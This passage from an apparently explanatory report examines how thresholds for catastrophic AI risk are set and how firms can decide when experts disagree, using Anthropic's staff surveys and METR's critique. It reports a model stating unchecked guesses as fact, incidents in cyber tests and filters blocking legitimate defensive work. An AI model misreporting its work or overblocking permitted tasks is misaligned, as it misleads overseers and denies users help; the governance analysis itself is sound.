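| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts disliked the statement that companies should set thresholds alone more than any other in the survey. They preferred panels of stakeholders, or governments and companies acting together. But of the survey's nine ways of justifying thresholds, basing them on people's preferences appears to have had the least support, well behind basing them on expert opinion. If tolerance is a value judgement, people's preferences should have had more support than expert opinion. The experts may have been thinking of the whole threshold, including the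 estimates behind it, or may have doubted that most people have stable preferences about such unfamiliar risks.

People from the private sector were less willing to tie capability thresholds to a level of risk, giving the idea an average score of −0.08, compared with 0.70 from everyone else. They made up only about a fifth of those who stated their sector, so this is weak evidence about the industry. If the difference is real, it matters because outsiders can't tell how much danger a company has decided to accept when its capability thresholds have no stated level of risk.

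Schuett and colleagues also analysed a public consultation, but only 45 people responded, and they were not typical members of the public. They had to log in to a website that few people outside AI policy visit, and they recommended 79 publications and other resources on thresholds, including 37 academic papers. One respondent objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Neither the survey nor the consultation asked people what probability of a catastrophe they would accept, so the results only cover who should decide and how.

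At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from AI companies, the EU's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds. Participants agreed that thresholds are full of value judgements, and the organisers warned that expressing a threshold in numbers can hide this. Some doubted that the precise limits used in aviation and nuclear power could be copied for AI, because AI systems are new, keep changing and have many uses. Others pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it.

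Older research suggests that the public and experts might well choose different risk tolerances. In work that the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths in a typical year. The other groups didn't expect many deaths from nuclear power in a typical year either, but they gave more weight to the possibility of a disaster, and to whether people had chosen the risk and could control it. This is partly a difference in values, and teaching people the death rates wouldn't remove it.

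Experts and the public seem to differ in a similar way over AI. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56% of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. But the two groups were almost equally likely to worry that the government would regulate AI too little. Pew's questions combine beliefs about what AI will do with feelings about whether that would be good, so the answers don't measure how much risk either group would tolerate. Researchers could measure that better by giving everyone the same probabilities and benefits and asking which combinations they would accept.

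### Who sets the tolerance for AI today

The company that builds a model usually also decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. It is supposed to take advice from trusted outsiders, including its own government where appropriate, but it doesn't need their agreement.

The law still largely leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign write their own criteria for accepting a risk and judge whether their models meet them. The AI Office can question the result, but neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but it also lets them choose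 the probability.

Under general risk-management standards, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes them, an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates the risk, and then compares the two. This order makes it harder to adjust the criteria to fit the estimate, but the same organisation can still carry out all three steps. An AI company that gets an unwelcome estimate can dispute it, and can usually change its own threshold too. The owner of an American nuclear plant can also dispute a risk estimate, but can't change the safety goals, which are set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

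## How can a decision be made on a range of views that has not been pooled?

A government that has chosen its risk tolerance and collected its experts' estimates can make a decision without combining those estimates. It can work out what each expert's view would mean for the decision, then consider all the results when it decides.

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, Keith (1996) argued against combining them routinely. The share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is right, because experts aren't selected in proportion to how likely their views are to be correct. Keith and Granger Morgan had recently asked 16 American climate scientists how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Most expected about 2 to 3°C, but one expected about 0.3°C, with very little uncertainty. An estimate that low implies a different account of how the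 atmosphere responds to warming, so a number halfway between it and the others is one that neither account predicts.

In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014), Morgan similarly advised running the whole analysis once for each expert and reporting the separate answers when experts make different assumptions about how the world works. Morgan and colleagues had done this in the 1980s for sulphur pollution from a coal-fired power plant. Disagreement among health experts affected the estimated deaths far more than disagreement among atmospheric scientists did. A single pooled estimate would not have shown which disagreement was worth resolving.

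An average of expert ratings can describe a view that none of the experts holds. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning they thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. Their average is 2. Anthropic published every rating as a separate dot, so readers can see the split.

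Separate analyses also show whether a disagreement affects the decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a company has three options for a new model. It can release the model as it is, release it with safeguards that cost $2 billion and cut the risk by 90%, or withhold it and lose $20 billion of benefits. Three experts disagree about the chance that releasing the model without safeguards would cause a catastrophe. The expected cost of each option under each expert's estimate is shown here in billions of dollars.

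| Expert | Chance of catastrophe | Release as is | Add safeguards | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 2.01 | 20 |
| David | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 2.1 | 20 |
| Elena | 1 in 20 | 50 | 7 | 20 |

None of the three would withhold the model, so the company can drop that option without deciding who is right. Carla's and David's estimates differ by a factor of ten, but both would release the model as it is. The safeguards become worthwhile at a chance of about 1 in 450, and only Elena's estimate is higher. The company therefore needs to look into the gap between David's estimate and Elena's.

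A decision-maker can also look for an option that does tolerably well on every view. Adding safeguards wastes about $1.9 billion if Carla is right, while leaving them out wastes $43 billion if Elena is right. In the same journal issue as Keith's article, Robert Lempert, Michael Schlesinger and Steven Bankes argued for a similar approach to climate policy, with strategies that governments could correct as they learned more.

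### The weights behind a decision

Defenders of pooling reply that a company can refuse to weight its experts on paper but not in practice. If it releases the model as it is, it acts as though Elena had very little chance of being right. Give Elena a weight of *w* and David the rest. Releasing the model without safeguards is the cheaper choice only if

$$0.05\,w + 0.001\,(1-w) < \frac{1}{450}$$

which means that *w* must be below about 2.5%. An executive who couldn't defend that figure can't easily defend the release either. A company that never writes its weights down may also act as though Elena's were 1% in one decision and 30% in the next, without any reason for the change.

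This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that keeping views separate avoids judgement. It is a weaker argument for pooling, because adding safeguards is the best choice for every weight on Elena's view from 2.5% to 100%. The company would have to pick one weight from that range to produce a pooled estimate, but it can make this decision if it believes only that the weight falls somewhere within the range. The exact weight matters when only a narrow range of weights would justify a choice.

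### Acting on a set of probabilities

Some reasonable-looking choices don't fit any fixed weights. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which makes sense only if they think black has a chance below one-third. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which requires a chance above one-third for black. No single probability of black fits both choices. Ellsberg thought these people were responding sensibly to how little they knew about the black and yellow balls.

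Imprecise probability represents that kind of ignorance with a set of probabilities, where the standard theory uses one. For the urn, the set contains every chance of black from zero to two-thirds. For a panel, it might contain each expert's estimate, or everything between the lowest and the highest. A wide set means that knowledge is poor. But a set doesn't give each option a single expected loss, so the decision-maker needs a further rule.

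The most cautious rule is to judge each option by the view in the set that gives it the worst expected result. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule a formal foundation in 1989. It explains the choices that Ellsberg described, because a bet on red has a known one-third chance of winning, while a bet on black might have no chance. In the company's case, the highest expected costs are $50 billion for releasing the model as it is, $7 billion for adding safeguards and $20 billion for withholding it, so the company would add safeguards. The company doesn't need to weight the views to apply the rule, but it must decide which views belong in the set.

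That decision can determine the outcome. Suppose a fourth expert, Farid, puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 2. The worst-case cost rises to $500 billion for an unprotected release and $52 billion for a protected one, so the company has to withhold the model. None of the other three experts wanted this, and the result would be the same if a hundred more agreed with Carla. A single panel member with an extreme view can veto a release, so a campaigner or a rival company would need only one nominee on the panel to stop it. Anyone who uses this rule therefore has to decide first whether a view is defensible, the same judgement a SSHAC team makes.

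The worst case also depends on which dangers people think to include. If a fifth expert argued that withholding the model would leave the market to a reckless competitor, at an expected cost of $60 billion, the choice under this rule would switch back to adding safeguards. A company that counted only the dangers of releasing models would think the rule is much more cautious than it is.

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed mixing the worst case with the best:

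$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{worst cost} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{best cost}$$

Here *α* is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses pessimism. With the first four experts and an *α* of 0.3, adding safeguards to the model scores about 17, below the 20 for withholding it, so the company can release the model with safeguards despite Farid's view. If *α* is above about 0.36, the company has to withhold the model. No evidence can show which *α* is correct, because it expresses an attitude to uncertainty rather than a belief. The rule also ignores everyone between the extremes, so the result is the same whether Farid is one of four experts or one of four thousand.

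Under a minority trigger, the company acts when a set share of the panel puts the risk above the limit for that action. Suppose the share is 30%. Elena and Farid, half the panel, put the risk above 1 in 450, the level at which safeguards become worthwhile, so the company adds safeguards. Withholding the model becomes the better choice only if the risk is above about 18%. Farid is the only one of the four experts who puts it that high, so the company doesn't withhold the model.

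This rule ignores how far each estimate is from the limit, so an expert at 1 in 400 does as much to trigger safeguards as Farid does. For a simple limit, it amounts to comparing a percentile of the panel's estimates with that limit, so it has the same faults as percentiles. It is also easy to weaken by inviting more people who think like Carla. On a very small panel it can become a veto again, since any trigger of 20% or less lets one member of a panel of five decide.

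### How much dissent should be enough?

The right share depends on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. A false alarm burdens a company and its users with unnecessary safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to the public as Fable 5.1, with filters that pass suspicious cybersecurity requests to an older model on most interfaces. The filters fired so consistently in the company's cyber tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like the older model. They cover work that could be defensive or offensive, so people protecting their own systems also lose the newer model's skill unless they obtain special access.

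Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed danger and *q* the probability that the danger is real. Safeguards are worthwhile when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{F}{M}$$

If a missed danger is four times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when *q*, the probability that the dissenters are right, is above 20%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A company that used the share of dissenters as its estimate of *q* could apply these thresholds directly to that share.

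Keith's objection applies here, because the share and the probability can be very different. A better trigger would depend on how often experts notice real dangers and how often they raise false ones. Suppose each of ten experts has a 40% chance of noticing a real danger and a 10% chance of seeing one that isn't there. Suppose also that they judge independently, and that the danger had a 10% chance of being real before anyone asked them. If *k* of them dissent, Bayes' rule gives

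$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.1}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.9}\right)^{10-k}$$

| Dissenters out of ten | Chance that the danger is real | Act if a missed danger costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 520 times a false alarm |
| 1 | 1.1% | 87 times |
| 2 | 6.5% | 14 times |
| 3 | 29% | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 71% | 0.4 times |

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, two dissenters should be enough to trigger safeguards. If it is 100 times as bad, one should be enough. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the company should add safeguards even if nobody dissents.

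The number of dissenters needed to justify safeguards also depends on how often experts are wrong. If each expert has only a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, one dissenter is enough when missing a danger is about 37 times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, instead of 87 times. A company could estimate experts' error rates on capability questions by checking their past answers. It can't do this for catastrophes, so the trigger would rest partly on guesswork. If the experts share sources, a second dissenter adds less evidence than the formula assumes, and the others' silence is less reassuring.

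### Safety margins and capabilities that nobody can rule out

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, requires the margin to allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, a model may become more capable after its assessment, testers may miss some of its capabilities, and users may find ways around its safeguards.

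The code leaves the size of the margin to the company. Suppose a company's limit is 1 in 1,000 and its margin is a factor of ten, so it acts on any estimate above 1 in 10,000. If it applies this margin to the panel's median, it is protected if an expert whose estimate is ten times the median turns out to be right. But Elena's estimate was 50 times David's. A fixed margin gives no expert a veto, but it protects against only a fixed amount of disagreement, and a company that chose its margin before seeing how far its experts disagreed may have made it much too small.

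For biological weapons, some companies now apply safeguards unless they can rule out that a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI did it two months later with ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 passed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. It said it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing this threshold, and it therefore gave Mythos 5.1 the same protections. These include real-time filters, rewards for people who report ways round them, and security against theft of the model. The higher threshold concerns models that can stand in for the rare specialists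 needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, but still restricted access to sensitive biological abilities.

Once safeguards are in place, it matters less who is right about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing the question in such cases. This reduces argument, but it also gives the company less reason to find the answer. A "cannot rule out" rule must also state how small a chance counts as ruled out. Otherwise, any one dissenter could prevent a risk from being ruled out.

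The November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 has a similar gap. In two exercises, volunteers had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task with the model's help. Thirteen of 16 volunteers in one exercise and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have done it in that time without the model, but graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model hadn't crossed the higher biological threshold, but complains that nobody has stated what result would have crossed it.

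Uncertainty can also raise a company's overall rating of a risk. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain, though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

### What Anthropic's staff said about automated research

Anthropic has placed the burden of proof differently for AI that automates AI research. By early 2026, its models had become too capable for most of the tests that used to show they were far from this threshold, so it relied heavily on surveying its own staff. It had already run such surveys for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model. The main question in the next survey was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

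| Model | Staff surveyed | Minority answers | How Anthropic handled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | 5 did not at first choose "unlikely" | Questioned those 5 again, then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 1 thought it could already replace such a researcher; 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | Did not question them again, and judged the threshold not crossed |

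METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the Opus 4.6 survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Staff read in the opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option such as "less than 1%".

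Anthropic explained that the five dissenters had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question again, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw only summaries of the conversations with the dissenters, and found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

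Following up only with the dissenters distorts the result, even if the follow-up is polite. Some of the eleven who said "unlikely" may also have misread the question, but nobody asked them, so clarification could reduce the number of dissenters but not increase it. In Delphi and IDEA, by contrast, everyone answers again.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic improved its reporting by giving the minority answers unchanged, though it added that it suspected the numbers would fall if it talked to the dissenters, as they had before. If the one and the four were different people, and the other 13 saw no chance of a replacement within three months, the panel's average probability was still about 17%. At that probability, precautions are worthwhile if missing the danger would do more than five times as much harm as a false alarm.

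There are two good reasons not to apply that sum mechanically. First, whether a model can replace an entry-level researcher is only a rough guide to the threshold, which by April required a model to replace Anthropic's whole research staff or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Second, people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier research.

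METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field of research, not because of the survey. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, made the decision on Mythos Preview without a vote. The company called it a qualitative judgement, based on talking to employees and watching how research was going.

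Anthropic didn't cite a new staff survey when it decided that its next two leading models, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, had not crossed the threshold. For Mythos 5, it relied mainly on evidence from daily use, along with measures of research speed that it did not publish. It published examples of mistakes from a sample of 886 sessions, in 41 of which the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact. It gave similar reasons for Mythos 5.1. Mistakes in daily work are better evidence than a survey of 18 people, but outsiders could no longer see how many of Anthropic's own researchers disagreed.

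By November the disagreement had spread beyond Anthropic. METR (2026), which had tested Mythos 5.2 in September, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. According to Mowshowitz, METR also estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

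Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. If METR's estimate measures the same thing, its central figure is just below the threshold and its upper figure is well above it. A company would then report crossing the threshold if it judged by the worst case, but not if it went by the central estimate. Outsiders can't easily judge how seriously to take the upper figure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.
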